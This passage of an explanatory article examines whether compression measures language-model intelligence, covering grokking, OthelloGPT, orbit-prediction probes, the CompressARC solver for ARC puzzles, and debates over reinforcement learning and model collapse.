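Compression has practical advantages over question sets for comparing base models. Huang and colleagues found that the correlation between compression and benchmark scores stops improving at about 3 million characters of text. Anyone can collect fresh text every few months, while writing new exam questions is slow and expensive. A model that scores far higher than its compression rate predicts is also worth checking for leaked test questions, as the Qwen models were.

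*Information Capacity* (2025) turns the idea into a measure of efficiency by dividing how much a model compresses text by the logarithm of the computation it uses. A small model that predicts nearly as well as a large one therefore scores well.

Other researchers use "compression" to describe what happens inside a network. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information about the input text a model's internal activations preserve, and how much of that information helps predict what comes next. An ideally compressed model keeps only the information that helps with prediction. Across six families of models, those closer to this ideal scored higher on six benchmarks. This compression is lossy, as in Chiang's analogy, but here discarding detail is associated with better performance.

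Model size can also confound such measures. *Compression Hacking* (2025) reports that one of them correlates at 0.935 with the number of weights. A revised version of the measure reduced this correlation to 0.43 and still correlated at 0.917 with ability.

The correlation also helps engineers choose training data. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) uses existing public models to find texts on which low loss goes with high benchmark scores, then selects more text of that kind. This avoids training a new model for each candidate set. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) applies the same idea and reports that a model with a billion weights scored 5.3 points higher on average than one trained on randomly selected text. It beat the best earlier selection methods by 2.2 points. Because researchers changed the data and saw scores rise, these experiments are stronger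 evidence than a correlation across finished models.

In *Entropy Law*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024) compress the training data itself, using an ordinary file compressor to choose examples for post-training. They look for a set that shrinks as little as possible, since a set that shrinks a lot is repetitive. Their method starts with examples that compress poorly on their own and adds those that overlap least with the ones already chosen. They find that models trained on such sets perform better, provided the quality of the examples stays about the same. This condition is essential because random characters would compress worst of all, but a model would learn nothing useful from them.

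## Whether predictors find the rule behind addition, Othello and planetary orbits

Benchmark scores tend to rise as code length falls, but researchers can't tell from either number how a model gets its answers. To find out, they need data generated by a process they know exactly, so they can look for that process inside the model. They have used sums, board games and planetary orbits.

### What the rule of addition saves

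To compress a file of a million sums of two random five-digit numbers, a longer version of the one Chiang imagined, any compressor has to store the questions, at about 33 bits each. The number of bits needed for the answers depends on the predictor. One that can't add has to spread its probability over about 180,000 possible totals, so each answer takes 17.2 bits, allowing for totals in the middle of the range being more common than those at the ends. A predictor that can add gives the right total a probability of almost 1, so it needs almost no bits for each answer.

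A third predictor might narrow each answer to ten equally likely values but be unable to choose among them. It would need log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to encode each answer.

| Predictor | Bits per answer | All answers (MB) | Questions and answers (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot add | 17.2 | 2.15 | 6.26 |
| Narrows the total to ten values | 3.3 | 0.42 | 4.53 |
| Can add | 0 | 0 | 4.11 |

The third predictor gets four-fifths of the available saving, and its file is only 10% longer than the best possible one, but it would answer only one sum in ten correctly. A predictor can compress this file well without the rule, which fits in a program of a few hundred bytes, but it needs the rule to achieve the best compression.

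Addition is in one way easier to learn by gradient descent than the digits of π, because partial progress lowers the loss. Each further digit of a sum that a network gets right saves another 3.3 bits. But sums are so rare in ordinary web text that the last 3.3 bits hardly change a model's average loss.

### Networks that learned to add on a clock

The clearest case of a network finding a rule is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 7 is 4. Researchers often use a "clock" with 113 hours, which has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trains a network on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and tests it on the other 8,939.

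Such a network first memorizes the training answers and fails on the other sums. Long after its training loss has fallen almost to zero, it suddenly starts to get the test sums right, which researchers call grokking. The training loss alone wouldn't reveal the change, because a network that has stored 3,830 answers and a network that can add both predict those answers almost perfectly. On the unseen sums, assigning equal probability to every possible answer gives a loss of 6.8 bits per answer, and confident wrong predictions give a higher loss.

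Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took a trained network apart and worked out its method. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and stores the position as a sine and a cosine. To add a and b, it adds their angles x and y with the formulas taught in school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

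sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, which is highest when the two coincide. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this differs from adding lengths along a line, as a slide rule does, because angles on a circle wrap around without an extra step.

One circle isn't enough in practice. With 113 positions, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2 degrees apart, so an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore uses several circles, on which each step forward covers a different number of positions. With three circles that have steps of 1, 20 and 45 positions, for example, the right answer scores 1 on each, for a total of 3. The answer that is off by one scores 0.998, 0.443 and −0.802, for a total of 0.64.

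The sudden improvement has a gradual cause, because the parts of the network that do the trigonometry form before the test loss drops, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains. Memorised answers add noise that hides their effect, and grokking happens while training clears those answers away. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the clearing to the penalty that engineers usually put on large weights during training. Storing more answers takes more weight, while the trigonometric method needs the same weight however many sums there are, so with enough examples the penalty favours the method. This works much like counting the size of the model in a compressed file, and it is why these experiments are evidence for the modelling reading. Even when the rule and the stored list fit the data equally well, the penalty can still favour the rule.

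*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication also learn to add on a circle. If the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of one base number, and you multiply powers by adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplication had looked like a counterexample because researchers who analysed these networks with the tools that had worked for addition found a mix of all frequencies. According to the paper, that mix came from ordering the numbers by size, and only a few frequencies remain when the analysis orders them by exponent.

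The result also does not depend on one kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But all these networks had only a fixed table of a few thousand sums to learn, while the sums in a language model's training data are scattered through trillions of words.

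### How a Claude model adds

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the activity inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, using what amounts to a stored table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. The model then combined the two results into 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which did not match what the researchers had seen inside it.

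The two paths correspond to the two parts of the saving in the file of sums. If the rough path narrows the total to the ten values from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. The rough path alone would compress sums fairly well, and the second path saves the last 3.3 bits. For two-digit numbers, combining them always gives the right answer if the estimate is close enough, so this is a real method of addition, though an unfamiliar one.

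Longer sums are a harder test because a carry can travel through many columns. A predictor could work out each digit of the total from only that digit's column and the one to its right. This is enough unless the column to the right adds up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. Whether a carry passes through then depends on columns further right, so the predictor has to guess, which adds 1 bit of loss. Its average loss is 0.1 bits per digit, compared with 3.3 for guessing every digit at random, so it achieves 97% of the possible reduction. But when it adds two 20-digit numbers, 19 digits of the total are open to this error, and each has about a 5% chance of being wrong. The predictor gets only about 38% of the sums completely right.

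Chiang suspected that GPT-3 didn't carry the one, which would be a failure of this general kind. A model can also avoid such failures by writing out the columns one at a time, so it never has to follow a long carry in a single step. It can also call a calculator, but neither method improves its one-step prediction.

### A board inside a model that saw only moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc that traps one or more enemy discs in a straight line between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. Someone who hears only the moves, such as "C5, then E6", has to keep track of the board to know which moves are legal.

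Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small Transformer on lists of moves from Othello games. The model, OthelloGPT, has 25 million weights and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can put a disc. They never gave it the rules, showed it a board or told it which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games.

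The top choice of the version trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. For the version trained on championship games, the rate was 5.2%. To check that the model hadn't just memorized games, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games. The model's error rate on the test games was still only 0.02%.

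To test whether the networks represented the board internally, they then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to predict from a network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes misclassified at each network's best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
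| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network is a control, because a powerful probe could in principle compute the board from traces of the moves, even if the network hadn't. The probe's error on the untrained network was 25%, so it couldn't do that here.

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, say E6 from white to black, and then let the network continue its prediction. They report that this let them control which moves the network predicted, which is good evidence that it uses its representation of the board to predict them.

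The linear probe's failure, like the tangle in modular multiplication, had a simple cause. The probe described the discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works well if it describes them as the current player's or the opponent's. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and finding similar features in all seven.

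*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps, in which the network updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves. If that account is correct, the modelling reading is right about Othello, because a network that only had to predict legal moves learned both the board and the rules that determine them.

### How much of the board the loss rewards

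*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that analyzed OthelloGPT and found a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover some situations. It also cites a study that found the same in a network doing arithmetic. The Othello finding doesn't contradict the probes, because a bag of rules can still keep an accurate record of the board. But it means that the network's procedure for updating the board is far longer than the rules of Othello.

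Vafa and colleagues also tested whether networks that play Othello well rely on the board position when they learn a new task. They randomly labeled each position 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 examples, and recorded its answers for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network groups games by board position, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position through different sequences of moves, and often give different answers for games that reach different positions.

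The pretrained Transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A Transformer of the same design with no pretraining on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict millions of moves had barely changed the first score and had lowered the second. The pretrained network often confused boards that had the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 at telling them apart, compared with 0.63 for boards whose legal moves differed.

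Log loss helps to explain this. In a random game, where every legal move is equally likely, a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over eight legal moves has a loss of 3 bits on the next move, compared with 5.9 bits if it spreads it over all 60 squares. Two boards with the same eight legal moves have the same best prediction, so the loss on the next move doesn't reward the network for telling them apart. The difference may matter for later moves, but a Transformer can process the whole list of moves again each time and compute what it needs then.

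Vafa and colleagues got the same outcome in a still simpler test. They trained networks on the steps of a walker who moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions and can't go past either end. Every network predicted only legal steps, but on new tasks the Transformer scored just 0.48 on a measure of whether it treated the same position alike. The legal steps are the same at the three middle positions, so once again training did little directly to make the network distinguish them.

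Other results in the same paper favour the networks. When the researchers fine-tuned them to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the pretrained Transformer was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the one without pretraining. It also did better at identifying whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half (96.5% against 85.5%). Learning to predict moves had therefore given it a good deal of reusable information about the board, even if it didn't sort new examples by complete positions.

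### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues based their main experiment on planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet that weakens with the square of the distance. The same force accounts for falling objects and the tides. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that both men's models worked equally well on the original task and that Newton's ideas also "were able to generalize to new tasks". The researchers asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's force.

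They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They turned each position into two tokens, one for each coordinate. Each token stood for one of 7,000 strips of space about 2 million kilometres wide. They then trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

It predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet would stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

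The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance.

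The test could be passed. When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple predictor the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so no one could work out the size of the force from the positions alone. They therefore included two known forces from each test system, leaving only the change with distance to predict. In another version, they trained the network on pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another meaningless formula.

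A small additional experiment tested three chatbots, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but the prompt called the forces only "outcomes". Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives a nearly constant number, such as 0.02118 and 0.02119 for the first two known values in the example prompt. Most of the chatbots' predictions were poor, although their training data surely included Newton's law. The experiment covered only five solar systems per model, and all three models date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

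Still, these orbits are an odd test of whether a predictor learns Newton's law of gravity. The planets in the simulation don't pull on one another, and the researchers generated the paths by solving Kepler's equation. A program can reproduce every position using ellipses and Kepler's rule for the speed along them, so adding a force wouldn't compress the data any further. The results therefore count against the idea that a good predictor automatically learns the deepest explanation of its data. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the best compressor contains some process that generates the data, because Kepler's rules are such a process.

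### Two replies in 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. The 7,000 tokens for each coordinate begin as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn that strip 3,500 is next to strip 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's group had released and found that it had learned this only roughly. Its internal map reproduced the broad layout of space but scrambled the detail, so a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. Without a good map, a network can't compute distances or their inverse squares well.

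They built a simpler version, with one planet per system and a sun of fixed strength, and gave the network ordinary numbers instead of tokens. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training prevented this, and the network then predicted better than the best version with tokens.

The number of earlier positions the network had access to determined what it learned. The table shows how well a linear probe could read two kinds of quantity from its activations, measured by R², where 1 is perfect.

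| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, a network can hardly avoid the force. To a good approximation, the next position is

next = 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × (pull of the sun at the current position).

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun of strength 1, with a time step of 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts that by 0.04 towards the centre, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that leaves out the pull is off by 0.04 at every step. With a hundred positions, a network can instead fit the ellipse and follow it.

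The network given more points also predicted better, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Its method was further from Newton's, and the researchers got Newton's law only by withholding data. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data. They also note that a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for.

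Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the test because fine-tuning changes the network and so may destroy what the test is meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with the network's weights frozen and trained only a linear probe on its activations. The probe's output followed the inverse-square law in solar systems unlike those in training, with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation fell to about 0.05. They found that the fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied instead on constants such as mass.

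Their experiments with simulated gases show that fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the frozen probe led to the formula E ≈ 1.48P for the energy, where the true factor is 1.5. In a simulated supernova, the networks had predicted the data badly and the frozen probe found almost nothing, but a fully fine-tuned network appeared to do well because it had learned the answer during fine-tuning.

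The two replies disagree about what was inside the original network. Liu and colleagues found a blurred map, and Internò and colleagues found a force. Both could be right, since a rough idea of distance may be enough for a correlation of 0.9 but too rough for an exact law. The larger disagreement is about what counts as having found the rule. A probe on a frozen network checks whether the information is there. Vafa's test measures whether the network uses that information when it learns something new from a few examples, which is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence. A network could pass the first test and fail the second, and neither reply shows that its network uses the force to solve a new task.

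### The structure of what?

Queloz and Beckmann's essay of September 2026 offers a way to sort these cases. They argue that compression is "promiscuous", contrasting Kepler's laws with a stenographer's shorthand copy of the same observations. The same data can shrink because someone has grasped how planets move or because someone has noticed which words the catalogue repeats. In their view, even a ZIP program detects some structure, though only in repeated strings. So they think we should ask which structure a system's compression relies on, and how deep that structure goes, rather than whether the system "merely compresses" or really understands.

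The network that learned modular addition relies on the structure of addition. OthelloGPT relies on the state of the board, though it may work that out through a long list of local rules. The orbit network relies on the regular shape of orbits, and researchers disagree about how much it has learned about gravity.

Code length alone can't tell these apart, as Queloz and Beckmann explain. Their measure, like the adjusted compression rate, counts the length of the model as well as that of the compressed data. Kepler's laws do very well by this measure on a table of planetary positions. They fail on moons pulled about by other bodies, on tides and on falling objects, each of which would need its own model. Newton's laws cover all these cases, so they give a shorter total when the data include them, but little advantage when the data are only planetary positions.

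They also list signs people use to recognise understanding in one another. Someone who understands a subject can handle unfamiliar and hypothetical cases, and their mistakes follow a pattern that reflects the limits of their model, while someone who doesn't understand it fails erratically. Getting five different laws of gravity from five samples of the same kind of data would count as erratic failure, unless fine-tuning caused the differences.

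The orbit experiments also illustrate why Queloz and Beckmann call compression the shadow of understanding rather than understanding itself. When each planet in the data orbits its star alone, a program based on Kepler's ellipses and one based on Newton's force compress the data to almost the same length, but only the Newtonian program can predict what would happen if a second star came near.

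## Solving ARC puzzles by compression alone

The orbit network trained on 20 billion tokens. CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University, instead starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), they report that it solves 20% of a standard set of reasoning puzzles.

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second, with every cell correct.

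### What a rule saves

A cell can have any of ten colours, so it takes 3.32 bits to store. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on another ARC solver, counts 3.32 bits for each cell and adds a few bits for the grid's height and width. A 10 by 10 grid therefore takes a little over 332 bits.

A rule that derives the output grids from the inputs can remove most of the bits needed to describe a puzzle. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) gives figures for one puzzle, using a hand-designed notation for shapes and positions and counting each example ten times. Without a rule, the output grids took 1,714 bits. With a fuller model of the inputs and outputs, they took none because they followed entirely from the inputs, though the model itself grew from 18 bits to 127. The total for the puzzle fell from 12,377 bits to 1,839.

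Liao and Gu treat solving an ARC puzzle as code golf, a game in which programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. The program must print every grid in the puzzle, but it may print any colours for the missing one. They expect the shortest program to fill it in correctly, because a program that computes the other outputs from their inputs would need extra code to treat the pair with the missing output differently.

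### How CompressARC counts bits

No one can search through all programs for the shortest, so Liao and Gu fix most of the program in advance. It contains a neural network with 76,000 weights, which turns random numbers into probabilities for the colour of every cell in every grid. Only the weights, the random numbers and a list of corrections to the network's output vary from puzzle to puzzle.

Encoding the corrections takes as many bits as the network's log loss on the known grids. The missing grid adds no bits, since there is no correct version to compare it with.

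The random numbers carry information about the particular puzzle. By default each one comes from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and costs nothing because the sender and receiver can generate the same numbers. Training can move a number's curve to a new mean μ and give it a new standard deviation σ. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new curve and the standard one:

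½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

A probability distribution that training leaves unchanged adds nothing to the code length. If training shifts a standard normal distribution to a mean of 3 and narrows its standard deviation to 0.1, that adds 6.3 nats, or 9.1 bits.

A real compressed file would contain the index of a random seed that produces suitable numbers. As with prequential coding, the search would take too long, so Liao and Gu only calculate the length of the index.

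The weights ought to count towards the code length as well. Liao and Gu show on their blog how to include them, using a term roughly proportional to the sum of their squares, but CompressARC leaves this term out, which they call "somewhat reckless". Even at one bit per weight, the network would take up 76,000 bits, whereas six grids of 20 by 20 cells take up about 8,000 uncompressed. CompressARC also penalises errors more heavily than information in the random numbers, so the total it minimises only approximates the code length.

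Because the weights don't count towards the compressed size, the network could store the known grids in them. This seems to have happened in a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of training, the information in one group of random numbers dropped sharply while the answer stayed the same, and Liao and Gu believe the network had memorised that information in its weights. They suggest fitting one set of weights to all the puzzles, which would leave less room for memorisation. This would be a small version of Sutskever's joint compression, but they haven't tried it because it would slow down their experiments.

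### One puzzle from start to finish

In a puzzle that Liao and Gu call Color the Boxes, light blue lines divide each grid into nine boxes. In the output, the middle box is magenta, the corners are black, the top box is red, the bottom one blue, the left one yellow and the right one green. The puzzle has two complete input-output pairs and a third input, so five grids are known and only the third output is missing.

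CompressARC trains for 2,000 steps. At each step it draws random numbers, produces all six grids, including the missing one, calculates the total loss, and adjusts the weights and the bell curves to reduce it.

| Training steps | Answer grid |
|---|---|
| 50 | Light blue lines in the right places, with much the same average colour everywhere else |
| 150 | Neighbouring cells have similar colours |
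| 200 | Blobs of colour that stop at the light blue lines, and black corners |
| 350 | The right colours in the four side boxes, with untidy edges and a trace of magenta in the middle |
| 1,500 | Correct, apart from occasional stray cells |

The program saves its guesses along the way, largely ignores the first 150 steps and submits the two grids that come up most often.

Liao and Gu then checked which random numbers still carried information. The numbers come in 18 groups, each with its own layout, such as one number for every row of every example. By the end of training, 14 groups carried almost none. Of the other four, one recorded which rows had light blue lines in each example, and another recorded which columns did. A third matched colours to directions, and the last marked magenta and light blue as colours with special roles.

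The rule extends to the unsolved grid because all three pairs share one colour-direction table. Assigning four colours to four sides takes log₂ 24, or 4.6, bits. Separate tables for the two complete pairs would take 9.2 bits and leave the third pair without one, so the shorter description is also the one that solves the puzzle.

Training doesn't always find this description. In some repeat runs, one of the four groups lost all its information, and CompressARC then typically failed to recover the right answer. Liao and Gu call the run described here lucky.

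### Scores, and what they leave out

ARC Prize, which runs competitions on these puzzles, gave the work third place among its 2025 paper awards. It lists CompressARC's scores as about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1, the original collection, and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder one from 2025. The ARC-AGI-1 range covers two sets of 400 puzzles, with CompressARC solving 34.75% of the easier training set and 20% of the evaluation set. CompressARC doesn't learn from either set as a whole, but Liao and Gu used the training puzzles when designing the network, so 20% is the fairer figure. The average person solves about 76% of the training set.

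CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an Nvidia RTX 4070, a gaming graphics card. With a quarter of the training steps, it scored 15% on the evaluation set. With a thousand guesses per puzzle instead of two, it would have scored 33.75%. So for about one puzzle in seven, CompressARC produced the right grid but didn't rank it among its top two guesses.

CompressARC can fill in hidden parts of a pattern, crop a grid, join dots with lines and move shapes a short distance. It can't count, rotate or copy shapes, repeat an operation many times, or tell whether a shape is all in one piece. Some failures are partial. In one puzzle that involves extending a pattern from the edge to the middle, it drew the first part correctly but went wrong near the centre. Liao and Gu think each ability comes from a layer they designed to provide it.

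### Knowledge built into the network

CompressARC trained on no other puzzles, web pages or books, so it is unusually clean evidence that compression can produce answers to new problems. The result is hard to explain as imitation because the answer grid wasn't in the training data.

The network's designers built a good deal of knowledge into it, though. If you shuffle the colours, reorder the pairs or flip all the grids, its output changes in the same way, so it doesn't have to learn that a rule works equally well in red and in green. Some layers shift a grid by one cell, and others carry information along a row, column or diagonal. The program also treats black as a special colour and ignores colours that don't appear in the puzzle. Before training, it checks whether the outputs are always the same size as the inputs.

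Some of this is knowledge that a solver is meant to have. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues say in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that ARC assumes only "Core Knowledge", such as ideas about objects, basic topology and whole numbers, which children typically have before the age of four. The rule about black and the check on grid sizes are closer to facts about the ARC format. A single program for all the puzzles would contain the design only once, and the design would shorten every puzzle's description, so Liao and Gu had good reason to make it elaborate. The Hutter Prize would count the code for the design towards the size of an entry, but the total that CompressARC minimises doesn't include it.

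To test an ordinary network under the same restrictions, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard design for processing images, on only the complete pairs of each puzzle. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation set, so training on a single puzzle isn't enough by itself. But the U-Net differs from CompressARC in both its design and its training objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of CompressARC's performance comes from compression and how much from its built-in symmetries.

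Other methods score much higher than CompressARC. A brute-force search through possible rules, which also used no training data, reached 40% on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a verified score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). Chollet's measure penalizes both a language model's huge training set and CompressARC's built-in knowledge, so the scores alone don't show which is more intelligent in his sense.

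### Chollet's objection

Chollet and his co-authors call the generalisation of such a compact network "remarkable". But Chollet doesn't think that intelligence is compression.

*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the view that intelligence is the capacity to find structure and use it to predict and act, and that finding structure is mathematically the same as compression.

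Chollet replies that compression fits a model to the past, whereas intelligence has to cope with a future that may be different. He imagines the shortest program that could have optimally guided a child through the first ten years of life. It would be useless for the next seventy because it would leave out everything that hadn't yet proved useful. Real children play, explore and remember many things that have no obvious use. Similarly, the trading strategy that best fits the last twenty years might be to buy Apple shares and later switch to Tesla, but a sensible investor holds a balanced portfolio. Chollet therefore regards compression as a tool of intelligence for keeping models simple, and he thinks a good model also keeps things that a perfect compressor would discard.

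Part of this objection depends on what the program compresses. The child's program compresses good behaviour, whereas a lossless compressor of the child's experience would have to keep every detail, useful or not. Similarly, "buy Apple, then Tesla" doesn't compress the record of share prices, since writing down each day's price would still take nearly all the original bits. A good compressor of prices would assign probabilities to many possible prices for tomorrow, which is the kind of information an investor needs to diversify. Chollet's point has more force against methods that keep only the shortest program. Solomonoff's predictor keeps every program that fits the data, so it already allows for futures in which the program it weights most heavily fails.

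Queloz and Beckmann offer a different reply by separating a learner's real goal from the one it can pursue in practice. The real goal is to find the model M that minimises

L(future data | M) + λ L(M),

where L is a length in bits and λ determines how much a simple model is worth compared with an accurate one. Nobody has the future data, so the learner minimises the same sum for past data and risks relying on patterns that won't last. On this account, Chollet's child and investor have compressed the wrong data.

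Anyone who gives this reply can still link intelligence to compression but must accept much of Chollet's point, because compressing the past well is no longer enough. Raising λ guards against long, overfitted models but wouldn't rule out the trading strategy, which is only a few words long.

Neither reply explains how a learner should choose which data to collect. CompressARC doesn't face that choice because each puzzle comes with all its examples. ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the test, consists of interactive tasks that Chollet and colleagues say require exploration, planning and working out what the goal is. A solver has to act to get most of the data it would compress.

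## Training beyond text prediction, and new mathematics

A language model now gets some of its training data by acting, as a solver for ARC-AGI-3 does. Until about 2024, a model spent nearly all its training predicting text that people had written. The leading systems of 2026 start the same way, but they then learn from their own attempts at problems. Some of the text they learn to predict also comes from earlier models. Pretraining on human text is still a form of compression, but the later training has other aims.

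### Rewards for correct answers

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model works on tasks that a program can grade, such as competition questions with known answers or code that must pass tests. It writes many attempts, usually reasoning at length first. Engineers then adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained this way, in September 2024.

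The Chinese company DeepSeek published a fuller account in January 2025. Its engineers rewarded a base model for correct answers in a fixed layout, without first training it on worked examples. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from about 16% to over 70%.

This training doesn't minimise the code length of the web, and it can increase it. Suppose 70% of the web pages that discuss a puzzle give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one. The best compressor of those pages assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which takes an average of 0.88 bits per answer. Rewards for correct answers might raise the probability of the right answer to 0.99. The model now solves the puzzle almost every time, but encoding the pages' answers with it takes an average of 2.0 bits each, because each wrong one takes 6.6 bits.

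Training on model-written text still minimises log loss, but on different text. If engineers replace a rambling forum thread with a clear model-written explanation, the next model learns to compress the explanation. It may also get better at predicting forum threads, but the objective doesn't require this.

Pretraining still matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a few thousand attempts will probably include a success. Picking out that success gives the model about 10 bits of information. If the chance is one in a trillion, the model will almost certainly never produce a correct attempt, so it will learn nothing.

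### Chiang's prediction about GPT-4

In his 2023 essay, Chiang predicted that OpenAI would do everything it could to keep text written by ChatGPT and similar models out of GPT-4's training data. He compared training on such text to repeatedly saving a JPEG, which loses more detail each time. He therefore proposed judging a model by whether a company would use its output to train the next one. He wrote that the analogy with lossy compression would stop applying once models produced output as good as their input, which he suspected would take a major breakthrough.

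For a while the evidence seemed to support him. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write a new training set of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that set and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

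When a model learns only from text generated by an earlier model, it loses rare material first. If a fact appears on average in one of every 1,000 passages the earlier model generates, a sample of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of omitting it, and the new model then has no way to recover it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers add new text to the old instead of replacing it. To see why this matters, suppose you estimate people's average height from 100 real people, and your estimate is typically off by 1 cm. You then invent 100 people whose heights vary around your estimate, and someone else estimates the average from those. If this continues and each generation of estimates uses only the latest invented people, each adds a new error of about 1 cm. The squares of independent errors add on average, so the typical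 error after n generations is √n cm.

If everyone keeps all the earlier data, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, and its error contributes only 1/n cm. The squares of these contributions add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Typical error, latest data only (cm) | Typical error, all data kept (cm) |
|---|---|---|
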